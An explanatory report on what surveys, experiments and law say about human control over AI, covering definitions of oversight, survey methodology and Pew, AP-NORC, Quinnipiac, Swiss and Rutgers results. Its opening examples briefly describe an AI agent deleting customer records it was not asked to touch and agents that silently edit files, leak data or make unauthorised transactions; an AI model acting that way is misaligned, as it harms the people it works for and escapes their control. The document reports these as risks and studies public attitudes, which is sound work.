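# Public demand for human control over AI: what surveys and experiments show, and what the law requires

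## What "human control over AI" can mean

Human control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to decide whether AI systems run, what they may do and when they must stop. Engineers have argued since the 1970s about how much control to leave to the operators of automated machines, legislators have written versions of human control into law, and pollsters now ask the public about it. These groups, and the people who answer the polls, do not all mean the same thing by it. Someone who agrees that "humans should stay in control of AI" may be thinking of a phone setting, a hiring manager, a parliament or a machine that nobody can switch off.

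### Four meanings of control

A warehouse clerk might encounter AI four times in one week. An update puts a chatbot on her phone, and she can't find a way to remove it. An employer rejects her job application an hour after she sends it, so soon that she suspects nobody read it. A regulator orders a toy company to stop selling a doll that contains a chatbot. On the news, she hears about an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A firm had told it to tidy some files, and it deleted customer records that nobody had asked it to touch.

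The chatbot on her phone raises a question of **personal control**, a person's say over whether and how AI enters his or her own life. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) addresses the "how" by keeping an agent's model, tools and task fixed and varying only the role of its user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives feedback and can pause the agent, but may have no means of taking over. An approver answers requests for consent, and an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. Developers choose among these roles, so even a very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step. But the paper defines a "user" as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, and the clerk never made one. Her complaint is about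 whether AI enters her life at all, so finer settings would not resolve it.

Her job application is a matter of **decision authority**, meaning whether a person or an AI system makes the final decision. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose dividing this authority by risk. AI would decide alone in routine work such as data entry, make proposals under human supervision in content moderation, and only support a human decision-maker in surgery or the use of weapons. They also require that the human's choice change the outcome. A doctor who disputes a diagnosis has authority in name only if the software cannot record the correction and act on it.

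With the doll, the clerk has no decision to make. The regulator exercises **institutional control**, the power of governments, regulators or courts to set rules for AI and to stop its use. The clerk may want a lot of institutional control and very little personal control, because she would rather have somebody competent check the toys than study their settings herself. The two can also conflict, since a ban takes the choice away from parents who wanted to buy the doll.

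**Loss of control** is the prospect that AI systems act in ways that nobody can correct or stop. The deleted records are at most a small example, since the firm noticed and could shut the agent down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists similar risks: agents may silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised financial transactions. Because some of that damage is irreversible, it is hard to distinguish an ordinary malfunction from a loss of control. A respondent who says she worries about AI "getting out of control" could be worried about losing money from her bank account or about human extinction.

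### In the loop and on the loop

Most of the technical terms describe who has the authority to decide. The broadest term, human oversight, covers any arrangement in which a person monitors an AI system and can intervene. Specialists distinguish two kinds. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a **human on the loop**, the system decides, and a person watches and can step in.

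*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing a person in the loop from a person on the loop by whether decisions would still be made without them. A person is in the loop if decisions would stop, and on the loop if decisions would continue but the person can intervene to change them. This test is clearer than judging how close the person stands to the machine, which is the difference the phrases suggest. For example, if the employer's recruiter goes on holiday and the rejection letters pile up unsent, she was in the loop, but if they go out as usual, she was at most on it.

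Both arrangements are points on a longer range, from "only a human decides" to "only the AI decides". The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version, a ten-step scale, in 1978. Shneiderman (2020) reproduces it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. The right-hand column below applies the steps to the clerk's application.

| Step | Who does what | The job application |
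|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help | A recruiter reads every application |
| 2–4 | The machine offers all the options, a few, or one | Software ranks the applicants; the recruiter picks |
| 5 | The machine acts if the person approves | The rejection goes out once the recruiter clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto | The rejection goes out at five o'clock unless the recruiter stops it |
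| 7–9 | The machine acts, then informs the person always, on request, or when it sees fit | The recruiter may learn of the rejection afterwards |
| 10 | The machine acts and ignores the person | Nobody at the company hears of it |

Baum and Laux put the dividing line between steps 5 and 6. If a recruiter isn't paying attention, no letters go out at step 5 but all of them go out at step 6, though the two steps may feel alike in a busy office. Past step 6, the person can be on the loop only if somebody can still undo what the machine has done, or at least change what it does next. Otherwise the person is out of the loop.

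The timing of the intervention matters too. An operator watching a screen can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others review decisions afterwards. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers, which can improve later answers but comes too late for the student who received a bad one. People can also set limits in advance. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car to show that one person may hold several of these positions at once. If the car needs the driver's consent to change lanes, she is in the loop for lane changes. If it picks its own route and she can override it, she is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to approve or override it, though somebody may have been able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

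Not everyone uses the terms this strictly. The European Commission's summary of the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists both as ways to secure oversight. It also lists a broader approach, "human in command", in which people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, and may also keep the power to override a particular decision. The guidelines themselves, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, define "in the loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and describe this as often "neither possible nor desirable". A capability to intervene is weaker than a duty to approve, so a recruiter with a veto might count as in the loop under that wording. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase more broadly still, to include people who label data or give feedback. They trace it to three separate traditions: aviation, where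 the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises force; and machine learning, where human responses train the model. A headline that the public wants "a human in the loop" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the respondents read.

Being in the loop also does not guarantee that a person exercises judgment. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, counts some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the weapon effectively operates on its own. Baum and Laux argue similarly that someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without thinking is in the loop but oversees nothing, and that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should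 question it, makes this a practical risk.

Shneiderman objects to the scale because a single line implies that every gain in automation reduces human control, an assumption he thinks designers have held for too long. A modern camera automates a great deal and still leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. An airbag has to act alone because there is no time for anyone to intervene, while people who play the piano want to do it all themselves. His examples are mostly tools that people use willingly, and the argument applies less easily to the clerk, for whom the employer's software is not a tool at all. It still helps readers of surveys avoid the common mistake of assuming that a person who asks for more human control is also asking for less AI.

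### Oversight by an official and a right to appeal

The recruiter in these examples works for the employer, whether she is in the loop or on it. The clerk did not choose her, cannot ask her to step in and will probably never learn what she did. Another protection is an **appeal**, the right of a person affected by a decision to have a human review it afterwards. The clerk starts it herself, and it concerns her case. EU law has provisions of both kinds. It requires that people effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and it gives individuals a right not to be subject to certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

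Oversight and appeal each have a weakness that the other partly covers. An overseer can notice that the software turns down everyone with a gap in their employment history, a pattern that no single applicant could see. But the overseer may be careless or under pressure to work quickly, and the applicant cannot tell. An appeal gives her some leverage, provided that she knows software was involved, has time to object and reaches a reviewer who can reverse the result. Many people will not bother to appeal. Appeals are also hard to place on the ten-step scale, because they are compatible with almost any step. For example, an employer could let the software decide alone and still guarantee every rejected applicant a human review. Somebody who wants "a human involved" in hiring might or might not be satisfied with that, and researchers cannot learn which from a question that leaves out appeals.

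### How to read a survey about control

The most basic question about a survey is how it recruited its respondents. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and an even split. Many online polls instead use volunteers from a standing panel, whom the pollster matches to quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. Nobody knows what chance a given person had of joining the panel, so the formula does not strictly hold. Such panels call for particular caution in surveys about AI, because people who fill in web questionnaires for small rewards are probably more at ease with computers than other people of the same age. Random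 samples have problems too, mainly that many of the people selected never reply. Volunteers can also serve quite well in an experiment, where researchers split them into groups at random and compare the groups.

Question wording can change survey results by more than sampling error does. The same person may well say yes to both "Should a human always make the final decision about who gets a job?" and "May an employer use software to sort applications if a recruiter checks the rejections?", and a campaigner could quote either answer. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which inflates support for any claim in agree-or-disagree form. The answer options matter as much as the question. If "it depends" or "don't know" is missing, people without a view have to pick a side, and if the only choices are "a human" and "AI", people who want the software to advise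 and the recruiter to decide have to choose "a human". Combining "strongly agree" with "somewhat agree" can produce a large majority even when most of the support is lukewarm. Pollsters also seldom say who the human would be, and respondents may picture somebody wiser and less hurried than the recruiter who would do the work.

Finally, people can state an attitude without considering what they would give up for it. The clerk can tell a pollster that she wants a human to read her application without thinking about whether an answer might then take six weeks, or whether the human might make more mistakes. Researchers can build these trade-offs into a choice experiment, also known as a conjoint, in which respondents choose between two options whose features vary at random. One hiring process might have a recruiter's final decision, an error rate of 10 per cent and a wait of a month, while the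 other has no recruiter, an error rate of 5 per cent and a wait of a day. Over thousands of such choices, the random variation isolates the effect of each feature. In an invented example, respondents pick processes with a human decision 60 per cent of the time and processes without one 40 per cent of the time, so a human decision raises the chance of being picked by 20 percentage points. If the higher error rate lowers that chance by 20 points, the average respondent would be about equally willing to choose a human decision with more errors or an automated one with fewer. This average can hide a minority who would accept no trade at all, and it depends on the values the researchers chose to test. The choices are also hypothetical. To find out whether people would actually give up money, time or accuracy for human involvement, researchers have to observe choices in which people stand to lose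 them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

General opinion polls show how many people want control over AI and, when pollsters repeat a question, whether that number is growing. They reveal little about what people mean by control. Surveys about particular decisions, in medicine, hiring, the courts or war, come closer to measuring views on decision authority, and can show whether people want a human involved everywhere or mainly where the stakes are high. Choice experiments measure how people weigh human control against accuracy, speed and cost. Studies of behaviour record whether people keep control when they could hand it over, though usually in narrow tasks with small sums at stake. Interviews and citizens' panels, in which a small group hears from experts and deliberates, cannot show what share of the country holds a view. They can bring out people's reasons, such as the clerk's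 wish that somebody should have to answer to her for the rejection, which a lower error rate would not satisfy.

All of this is evidence about public demand. Whether that demand is worth meeting in the form people ask for depends on how well human overseers perform and what the law requires of them, and asking the public can't settle either question.

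## Opinion polls on control over AI

### Two questions about personal control

The most direct poll questions about personal control come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation. Its *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 how much control they thought they had "in whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in your life". Thirteen per cent said a great deal (4 per cent) or quite a bit (9 per cent), 30 per cent said some, and 57 per cent said not too much (40 per cent) or none (17 per cent). Asked which of two statements better described their feelings about the control they had, 61 per cent chose "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life", 17 per cent were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21 per cent were not sure.

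Pew recruits its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses, so the survey uses a probability sample. Of the panel members Pew invited, 88 per cent took part. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 per cent, which also accounts for people who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on education, race, past vote and other characteristics. Weighting can't remove a difference in attitude between people who agree to answer surveys for years and people who ignore the letter. The margin of sampling error is only 1.6 percentage points, so this possible bias is the larger worry.

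Pew's two questions are worded slightly differently. Most respondents reported little control over *whether* AI enters their lives, and most wanted more control over *how* it does. Pew did not ask if they wanted more power to refuse AI altogether. Many people probably missed the difference and answered both questions with the same general feeling. If so, the 61 per cent who wanted more control include some who want better settings and some who want to be able to turn AI off.

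The question's wording and answer options also limit what can be concluded from the figure. Respondents could not say that they would rather leave the matter to a regulator, which some may have preferred. The question also did not mention any drawback to having more control, such as the time spent adjusting settings.

Pew had asked the same questions in August 2024, and in 2024 it also put them to AI experts.

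| Answer (per cent) | US adults, August 2024 | US adults, June 2025 | AI experts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a great deal or quite a bit of control | 14 | 13 | 23 |
| Has not too much control or none | 59 | 57 | 46 |
| Would like more control | 55 | 61 | 57 |
| Comfortable with the present amount | 19 | 17 | 38 |
| Not sure | 26 | 21 | 4 |

The share of adults who wanted more control rose by 6 points in ten months, well beyond sampling error. Answers about how much control people felt they had barely changed, so there is no sign that a feeling of losing control caused the rise. The share who were not sure fell the most. These net changes cannot show which individuals changed their minds, but the simplest explanation is that some people without a view in 2024 had formed one by 2025. Consistent with this, the share who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 40 to 47 per cent over the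 same months. The data do not suggest a general increase in anxiety, because the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, reported the experts' answers. The technology news site eWeek gives their number as 1,013. Experts were about as likely as the public to want more control, mainly because a quarter of the public had no opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, about 74 per cent of the public wanted more control, compared with 60 per cent of the experts. Experts were also twice as likely as the public to be comfortable with the control they had. The similar overall figures therefore do not show that knowing more about AI does nothing to weaken the wish for control.

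Among the experts, 67 per cent of women and 54 per cent of men wanted more control over AI, as did 61 per cent of those at universities and 50 per cent of those at private companies. University and company experts were almost equally likely to say they had little or no control (47 and 46 per cent), so they disagreed about how much control a person should have rather than how much they had themselves. There is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, and a different definition of "expert" would change these percentages.

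Pew measured how much control people think they have, which may be much more or less than they actually have. Seventy-nine per cent of the experts believed that people in the United States interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27 per cent of adults said they did so themselves. People who do not realise that AI helps decide what they see on social media cannot judge how much control they have over it. In 2025, 53 per cent of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, and 76 per cent thought it extremely or very important to be able to. Kennedy and colleagues relate this to the desire for more control. The link is plausible, since people have to notice AI before they can refuse it, but Pew did not ask respondents whether they saw it that way.

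Many people who want more control are also willing to use AI. In the June 2025 survey, 73 per cent of adults were willing to let AI help them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, though only 13 per cent would let it help a lot. Since 61 per cent wanted more control, at least 34 per cent of adults must have given both answers (61 + 73 − 100). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a similar divide between using AI and having it make decisions about oneself.

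Pew also asked whether people would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. Fifty-four per cent said no, down from 63 per cent in 2024. The share saying yes stayed at 13 per cent, while "not sure" rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Over the same months, more people came to want control. The two trends are compatible if people want to choose when to rely on AI, but together they are a reason not to read the 61 per cent as opposition to automation.

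It is unclear whether demand for control has grown since June 2025. The released part of Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the questionnaire for a June 2026 survey, contains neither control question, but Pew has held back other questions, so a newer figure may yet appear. The survey did repeat the question about concern and excitement, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, in a sample of 3,488 adults according to the research firm SSRS (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that this share was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and has barely changed since. These figures, which journalists often use to measure general unease about AI, are a poor substitute for a question about control, because the wish for more control rose by 6 points while concern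 was flat.

### Polls about AI escaping human control

About 8 in 10 US adults consider it extremely or very important that their government make sure AI remains under human control, according to a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed. The Los Angeles Times reported the result in October in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Of the recent figures, this one is closest to the slogan that humans should stay in control, and it will probably become the most quoted.

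The question combines two of the four meanings of control. The danger in the question is loss of control, and the remedy is government action, a form of institutional control. Respondents could call this important because they fear that machines will turn on people, or because they distrust the companies that build AI. There are few obvious reasons to call it unimportant, other than a belief that the government should stay out of the matter entirely.

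Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the newspaper interviewed, mixed these ideas. He said people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About the future of AI he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", which is a complaint about personal control. If he had taken part in the poll, his answer would have been in the same category as that of a researcher who worries about human extinction.

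Two other polls from September 2026 distinguish the fear of AI acting on its own from the fear of people misusing it. YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults from its online panel of volunteers for CBS News between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worry about people using the models to harm others. YouGov weighted the answers by gender, age, race, education and past vote. CBS gives a margin of error of 2.5 points, which is only approximate for a volunteer panel.

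In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73 per cent of people were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans are nevertheless "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others". Two pollsters found this order of concern using different questions, which makes it more credible than either result alone. The order also matters for understanding what the public is asking for, because a reliable off switch would help against a machine that acts by itself but would do nothing against a fraudster using a chatbot that is already under human control.

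Most people who have these fears still want AI to exist. In the CBS News poll, very few Americans wanted to stop its development completely. They preferred to slow it down, and more of them saw the government's role as restricting AI than as promoting it. Some were optimistic about medical discoveries, and most thought that the United States needs AI to stay competitive and must develop it faster than China. It isn't obvious how a country could slow down and also move faster than its main rival, but respondents don't have to resolve that conflict when a poll asks about each topic separately.

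All three polls appeared after a series of incidents with AI agents between July and September 2026, and after leaders of AI companies had begun to call for a slowdown. It is unclear whether these events raised the fear of losing control, because testing that would require answers to the same question from before and after the summer. The closest comparison is on the speed of AI's development. In February 2026, 63 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the October AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent thought it was developing too fast.

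The two figures are nearly identical, but the pollsters offered different answer options. Pew let people say that they were not sure, and 16 per cent did. In the AP-NORC results, "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 99 per cent, so almost everyone chose one of the three. Excluding the unsure, 75 per cent of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. Depending on how the unsure would have answered if they had to choose, opinion may have stayed the same or even softened a little. The comparison does not support the idea of a sharp rise, though a question about speed is at best a rough guide to how people feel about control.

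Poll answers may also depend on what people picture when they hear "AI". In the same February survey, Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction and less than half a per cent mentioned AI agents. So when respondents say that AI should stay under human control, more of them are probably thinking of something like ChatGPT than of the agents that specialists now discuss in debates about control. First associations are only a rough guide to what people know, and these date from before the summer's incidents. Even so, a poll that described an agent and what it had done might get rather different answers from one that just said "AI".

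### How the format changes the answer

Participants in the AP-NORC poll rated several goals for the government, one at a time. About as many people gave a high rating to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. If 80 per cent rated each goal highly, at least 60 per cent must have rated both highly (80 + 80 − 100). Such ratings are useful for identifying goals with less support, such as competing with China, which slightly fewer than half rated highly. But the ratings can't show which of two popular goals people would put first.

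Agree-or-disagree statements have the same weakness. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay written by a pollster in July for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, draws on the pollster's own research on business owners and senior executives. In that research, 86 per cent agreed that full ownership and control over the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority for their business, but nobody had to say which other priority should come second to it. "Control" also had a different meaning here. These executives wanted to keep rivals from benefiting from their data, and 56 per cent of them worried that rivals would.

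The same essay describes a question that did force US voters to choose whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. This does not contradict the 8 in 10 who want the government to keep AI under control. If eighty out of a hundred voters consider both problems very serious, sixty of the hundred could still pick the economy when they can pick only one. It would then be true both that most voters worry more about the economy and that four in five want human control. Neither figure would show how far apart the two worries are, because a voter who picks the economy but finds both almost equally alarming counts the same in a forced choice as one who finds the idea of runaway AI ridiculous.

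The essay argues that the two options are not really separate for workers and business leaders. In focus groups, young Americans said that AI was shifting power and control towards employers and away from people like them. If respondents understand control this way, their worry about the economy may already be a worry about control, and the poll makes them choose between two descriptions of the same concern. The argument has some merit, but it defines control so broadly that nearly any grievance about AI would qualify, including Theusch's fear of losing his job, which does not depend on whether the AI obeys its owners.

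A middle option can change a result just as much. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, illustrates this, although it did not ask about control. In that survey, 39 per cent of Americans said AI does more harm than good, 9 per cent said it does more good than harm, and 52 per cent chose "equal amounts". In the research for the Foundation for American Innovation essay, by contrast, 42 per cent of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful, which left at most a fifth for any other answer. The questions also differ in that Gallup asked about the present and the other survey asked about the future. Still, the gap between 9 and 42 per cent is too wide to quote either figure without saying what the other options were.

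### What people mention without a prompt

Pollsters can avoid suggesting answers by asking open-ended questions. In June 2025 Pew asked respondents to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57 per cent rated them as high or very high. It then asked half the sample to give the main reason for their rating in their own words. Of the 1,515 people in that half who had rated the risks as high, 27 per cent mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or dependent. Eighteen per cent mentioned false or unreliable information, 17 per cent human control of AI, 11 per cent misuse for scams and hacking, and 9 per cent job losses.

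Multiplying the two percentages (0.17 × 57) shows that about 10 per cent of American adults both saw high risks in AI and named control as a main reason. With 1,515 respondents, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9 to 11 per cent. The estimate leaves out people who considered the risks medium, because Pew did not ask them for a reason. Even if they had named control just as often, the total would be only about 14 per cent. Another 16 per cent of those asked gave no answer, and some of them may have had control in mind.

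Open questions undercount concerns that people hold but do not think of at that moment, because most people write down the first thing that comes to mind and stop. The gap between 10 per cent and 8 in 10 is therefore weak evidence that pollsters create most of the demand for human control by asking about it. Answers about jobs show a similar gap. About 8 in 10 Americans also want the government to protect workers, and Gallup found that 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Yet by the same arithmetic, only about 5 per cent of adults named job losses as a main reason for seeing high risks (0.09 × 57), and few people would say that pollsters invented the fear of unemployment.

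The order of the two concerns also depends on the format. In the ratings, control and jobs were about level. In the forced choice, the economy was ahead. In the open answers, almost twice as many people mentioned control as job losses. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the open answers are a year older than the others and, according to Gallup, the share of people expecting job losses rose by 6 points in between. Pew's answers also came only from people who already saw high risks, and they may be more inclined than the average voter to think about catastrophes. "Disruption in the economy" is also broader than job losses. But at least some of the difference must come from the questions themselves, and it would be unwise to conclude from any one of these polls that Americans worry more about control than about work, or the reverse.

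It is also uncertain what the 17 per cent meant. Staff at Pew Research Center sorted the answers into categories, and the control category combines "AI taking over" (9 per cent) and "No control over AI" (8 per cent). The label "AI taking over" seems to refer to loss of control in the strict sense, and if every answer under it meant that, about 5 per cent of adults named this fear unprompted. But the phrase is ambiguous. A teacher whom Kennedy and colleagues quote wrote that AI "is slowly taking over from us" such human traits as curiosity and critical thinking. They present her answer as an example of the erosion of human abilities, which seems right, but staff could easily have put a shorter answer with the same words in the control category.

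Kennedy and colleagues illustrated the concern about control with a response from a man in his sixties, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected the technology to outpace people's ability to foresee its effects, good and bad, and thought this would make it extremely difficult to put policies and legislation in place. He was writing about control by institutions, not about machines that refuse to switch off. One answer cannot show what the other respondents had in mind, but his doubts are common. In February 2026, 67 per cent of adults told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Many Americans therefore want the government to keep AI under human control but doubt that it can.

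## Surveys on who should make the decision

People who agree that AI should stay "under human control" may still disagree about what the human should do. In surveys on decision authority, researchers name a decision, such as whether a bank grants a loan, and ask people to choose among several ways to divide the work between a person and a machine. One option is software that only advises the loan officer. Researchers can also offer the same options for several decisions to find out where people most want a human involved.

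### Seven decisions in Switzerland

In the most detailed example, the Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues put the same questions to 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and to 1,488 in July and August 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves, in November 2022. By the second, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of it and 45 per cent had tried it.

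Both waves covered seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting a liability insurance premium based on a person's claims history, granting a loan, making a medical diagnosis, choosing which job applicants to interview based on their CVs, stopping a patient's therapy, and releasing a prisoner. For each one, respondents picked the best way to decide from four options: an AI system alone, an AI system with a human who "should always check the decision and intervene if necessary", a human with advice from AI, or a human without any involvement of AI.

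Baumann and colleagues classify the checked AI decision as human on the loop, but "always check" could mean checking before or after decisions take effect. Under the test that Baum and Laux propose, the classification depends on whether decisions would go out without the checker. Some people who chose this option may have pictured a recruiter who approves each rejection letter before it is sent.

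Before the questions, respondents read a definition of AI as software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, with examples such as voice assistants and facial recognition. The researchers told them to disregard "unrealistic" systems like the murderous computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. If people followed this instruction, their answers are about who should make decisions and reflect little fear of runaway machines, which makes them easier to interpret than those in most polls. The researchers are not certain that everyone did, and they acknowledge that the instruction may have discouraged people from voicing worries they had just been told were unrealistic.

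The polling firm gfs Bern filled quotas for age, gender and language region, so its sample requires some of the same caution as a volunteer panel. Nearly half of the respondents in each wave had a university degree, and the firm also weighted the answers to match the Swiss population on education and political orientation. About a third of the people who started the questionnaire in 2022, and over a quarter in 2023, dropped out or failed an attention check.

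| Best way to decide (average over seven decisions, per cent) | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9 | 6.7 | −1.2 |
| AI decides, a human checks | 30.0 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| A human decides with AI advice | 42.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Human only | 18.0 | 25.5 | +7.5 |
| Don't know | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

Campaigners on either side could cite this table. In 2023, people wanted a human to make the decision in 66 per cent of answers and accepted AI in some role in 73 per cent. Both figures include the most popular answer in both waves, which was that a human should decide with advice from AI.

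### What grew between 2022 and 2023

The researchers also condensed the four options into an average. Score the answers from 1 for "AI only" to 4 for "human only" and leave out the people who didn't know. The mean for 2022 is then

(7.9 × 1 + 30.0 × 2 + 42.1 × 3 + 18.0 × 4) / 98.0 ≈ 2.72,

and the same sum for 2023, divided by 98.9, gives about 2.86. The mean rose by 0.14 of a step, which sounds like a slight drift towards more human involvement.

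When the mean rose by 0.14, "human only", meaning no AI in the decision, was the only answer that gained support. "AI decides, a human checks" lost the most, and the changes in the other two substantive answers were too small to distinguish from chance. The mean would have risen by the same amount if 14 people in every 100 had moved from "AI decides, a human checks" to "a human decides with AI advice", but that would have suggested that the public wants stronger supervision. Baumann and colleagues summarise their result as an increased demand for human oversight, which is misleading if oversight means a person monitoring an AI system, because support for that arrangement fell.

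Hiring was a partial exception. The share who would let AI decide with a human check rose slightly, from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent, though it started below the average.

A separate question asked how acceptable it would be if an AI system made the decision. Averaged over the seven decisions, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9 to 30.1 per cent. Acceptance fell significantly for most of the seven decisions, but the paper gives the number as four in the caption of its main chart and five in the text. Its tables of overall results do not show which is correct, because they average across the decisions.

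ChatGPT is the most obvious possible cause of the rise, and Baumann and colleagues show that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI roughly tripled over the period they examined. But the survey had only two waves, so anything else that happened between early 2022 and mid-2023 could also have contributed. The rise also differed greatly between language groups, although people in both regions could use the same chatbots. The share who wanted only humans to decide on stopping a therapy went from 30 to 56 per cent among French speakers and from 28 to 32 per cent among German speakers. The researchers suggest that French- and German-language media covered AI differently, which is plausible, but they did not test this. Figures for one language group are less precise than those for the whole sample, so the jump to 56 per cent may overstate the change.

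The results also differed by education. Among people with only general education, the share who wanted no AI in medical diagnosis rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Their average acceptance of an AI diagnosis fell, while university graduates' acceptance barely changed.

### Keeping AI out altogether

The wish to exclude AI looks stronger still in the United States. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers researchers, surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026, using online volunteers matched to quotas. It asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent wanted no AI involved. Some would let AI assist without making the final call, including 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. On parole, at least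 10 per cent gave some other answer (100 − 54 − 10 − 26), perhaps because they would let AI decide under supervision or had no opinion.

A year earlier, in the summer of 2025, a similarly small share of New Jersey residents (7 to 9 per cent) would have given AI the final say in the same five matters, according to Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*. These figures cover only one state, so they can't establish a national trend.

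Much of the gap between the American figures of 45 to 54 per cent and the Swiss average of 25.5 per cent comes from the choice of decisions, so it does not show that Americans are twice as hostile to AI or that opposition doubled in three years. The Swiss average includes fake news and insurance premiums, where people were fairly relaxed about AI. For hiring, stopping therapy and releasing prisoners, about 40 per cent of Swiss respondents in 2023 wanted only humans. Baumann and colleagues also give about 40 per cent for medical diagnosis, but the figure must have been lower, because even in the least educated group, which was the most inclined to exclude AI from diagnosis, only 31 per cent did so. The remaining difference of 5 to 15 points could reflect the country, the date, the answer options or the type of sample.

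People who want no AI at all want more than for a human to have the final say, since they also reject the option in which a human decides with advice from AI. The surveys did not ask them why. They may expect a busy official to follow whatever the software recommends. They may distrust the firms that sell it, or object to a machine processing their file at all. Or they may simply dislike AI in general and have chosen the answer closest to that view. These motives call for different remedies, and a rule that puts a human in the loop would address few of them.

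Some of the people who want AI kept out of these decisions have used it. In the Rutgers survey, 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, and at least 45 per cent wanted AI kept out of each of the five decisions. For each decision, at least 17 per cent of adults must therefore be in both groups (72 + 45 − 100).

Respondents agreed more about disclosure. Seventy-six per cent said employers should reveal when AI evaluates workers or applicants. About as many said the same of companies' decisions about customers and schools' evaluations of students, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed with any of these. Disclosure is easier to provide than a human decision, and a right to appeal is of little use without it.

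### A scan reader better than a doctor

Most US adults would want a human involved in reading a medical scan even if AI were better at it, so an assumption that AI makes more mistakes may not fully explain their reluctance to rely on it alone. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned a random sample of 1,397 US adults and asked whose reading of a scan they would rely on if an AI tool had proved better at the job than a person. Only 3 per cent would rely solely on the AI, 14 per cent would rely solely on a human, and 81 per cent wanted a combination of both. No more than 5 per cent of any age, income or party group chose the AI alone.

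Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, attributed the result to a lack of trust in AI. Distrust may well play a part, but the 81 per cent need not be distrustful. The question's premise was that the AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than the two together. A patient who fully believed this could still sensibly ask for both, because two readers who make different mistakes can catch some of each other's. Respondents had no information about whether a human checker improves on a good machine in practice.

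The word "combination" also leaves unclear whose judgement prevails if, for example, the software detects a tumour and the radiologist doesn't. Some of the 81 per cent may have wanted a doctor who consults the software, and others software supervised by a doctor. This result is therefore weaker evidence about who should decide than the result of the Swiss question, which separated the two options.

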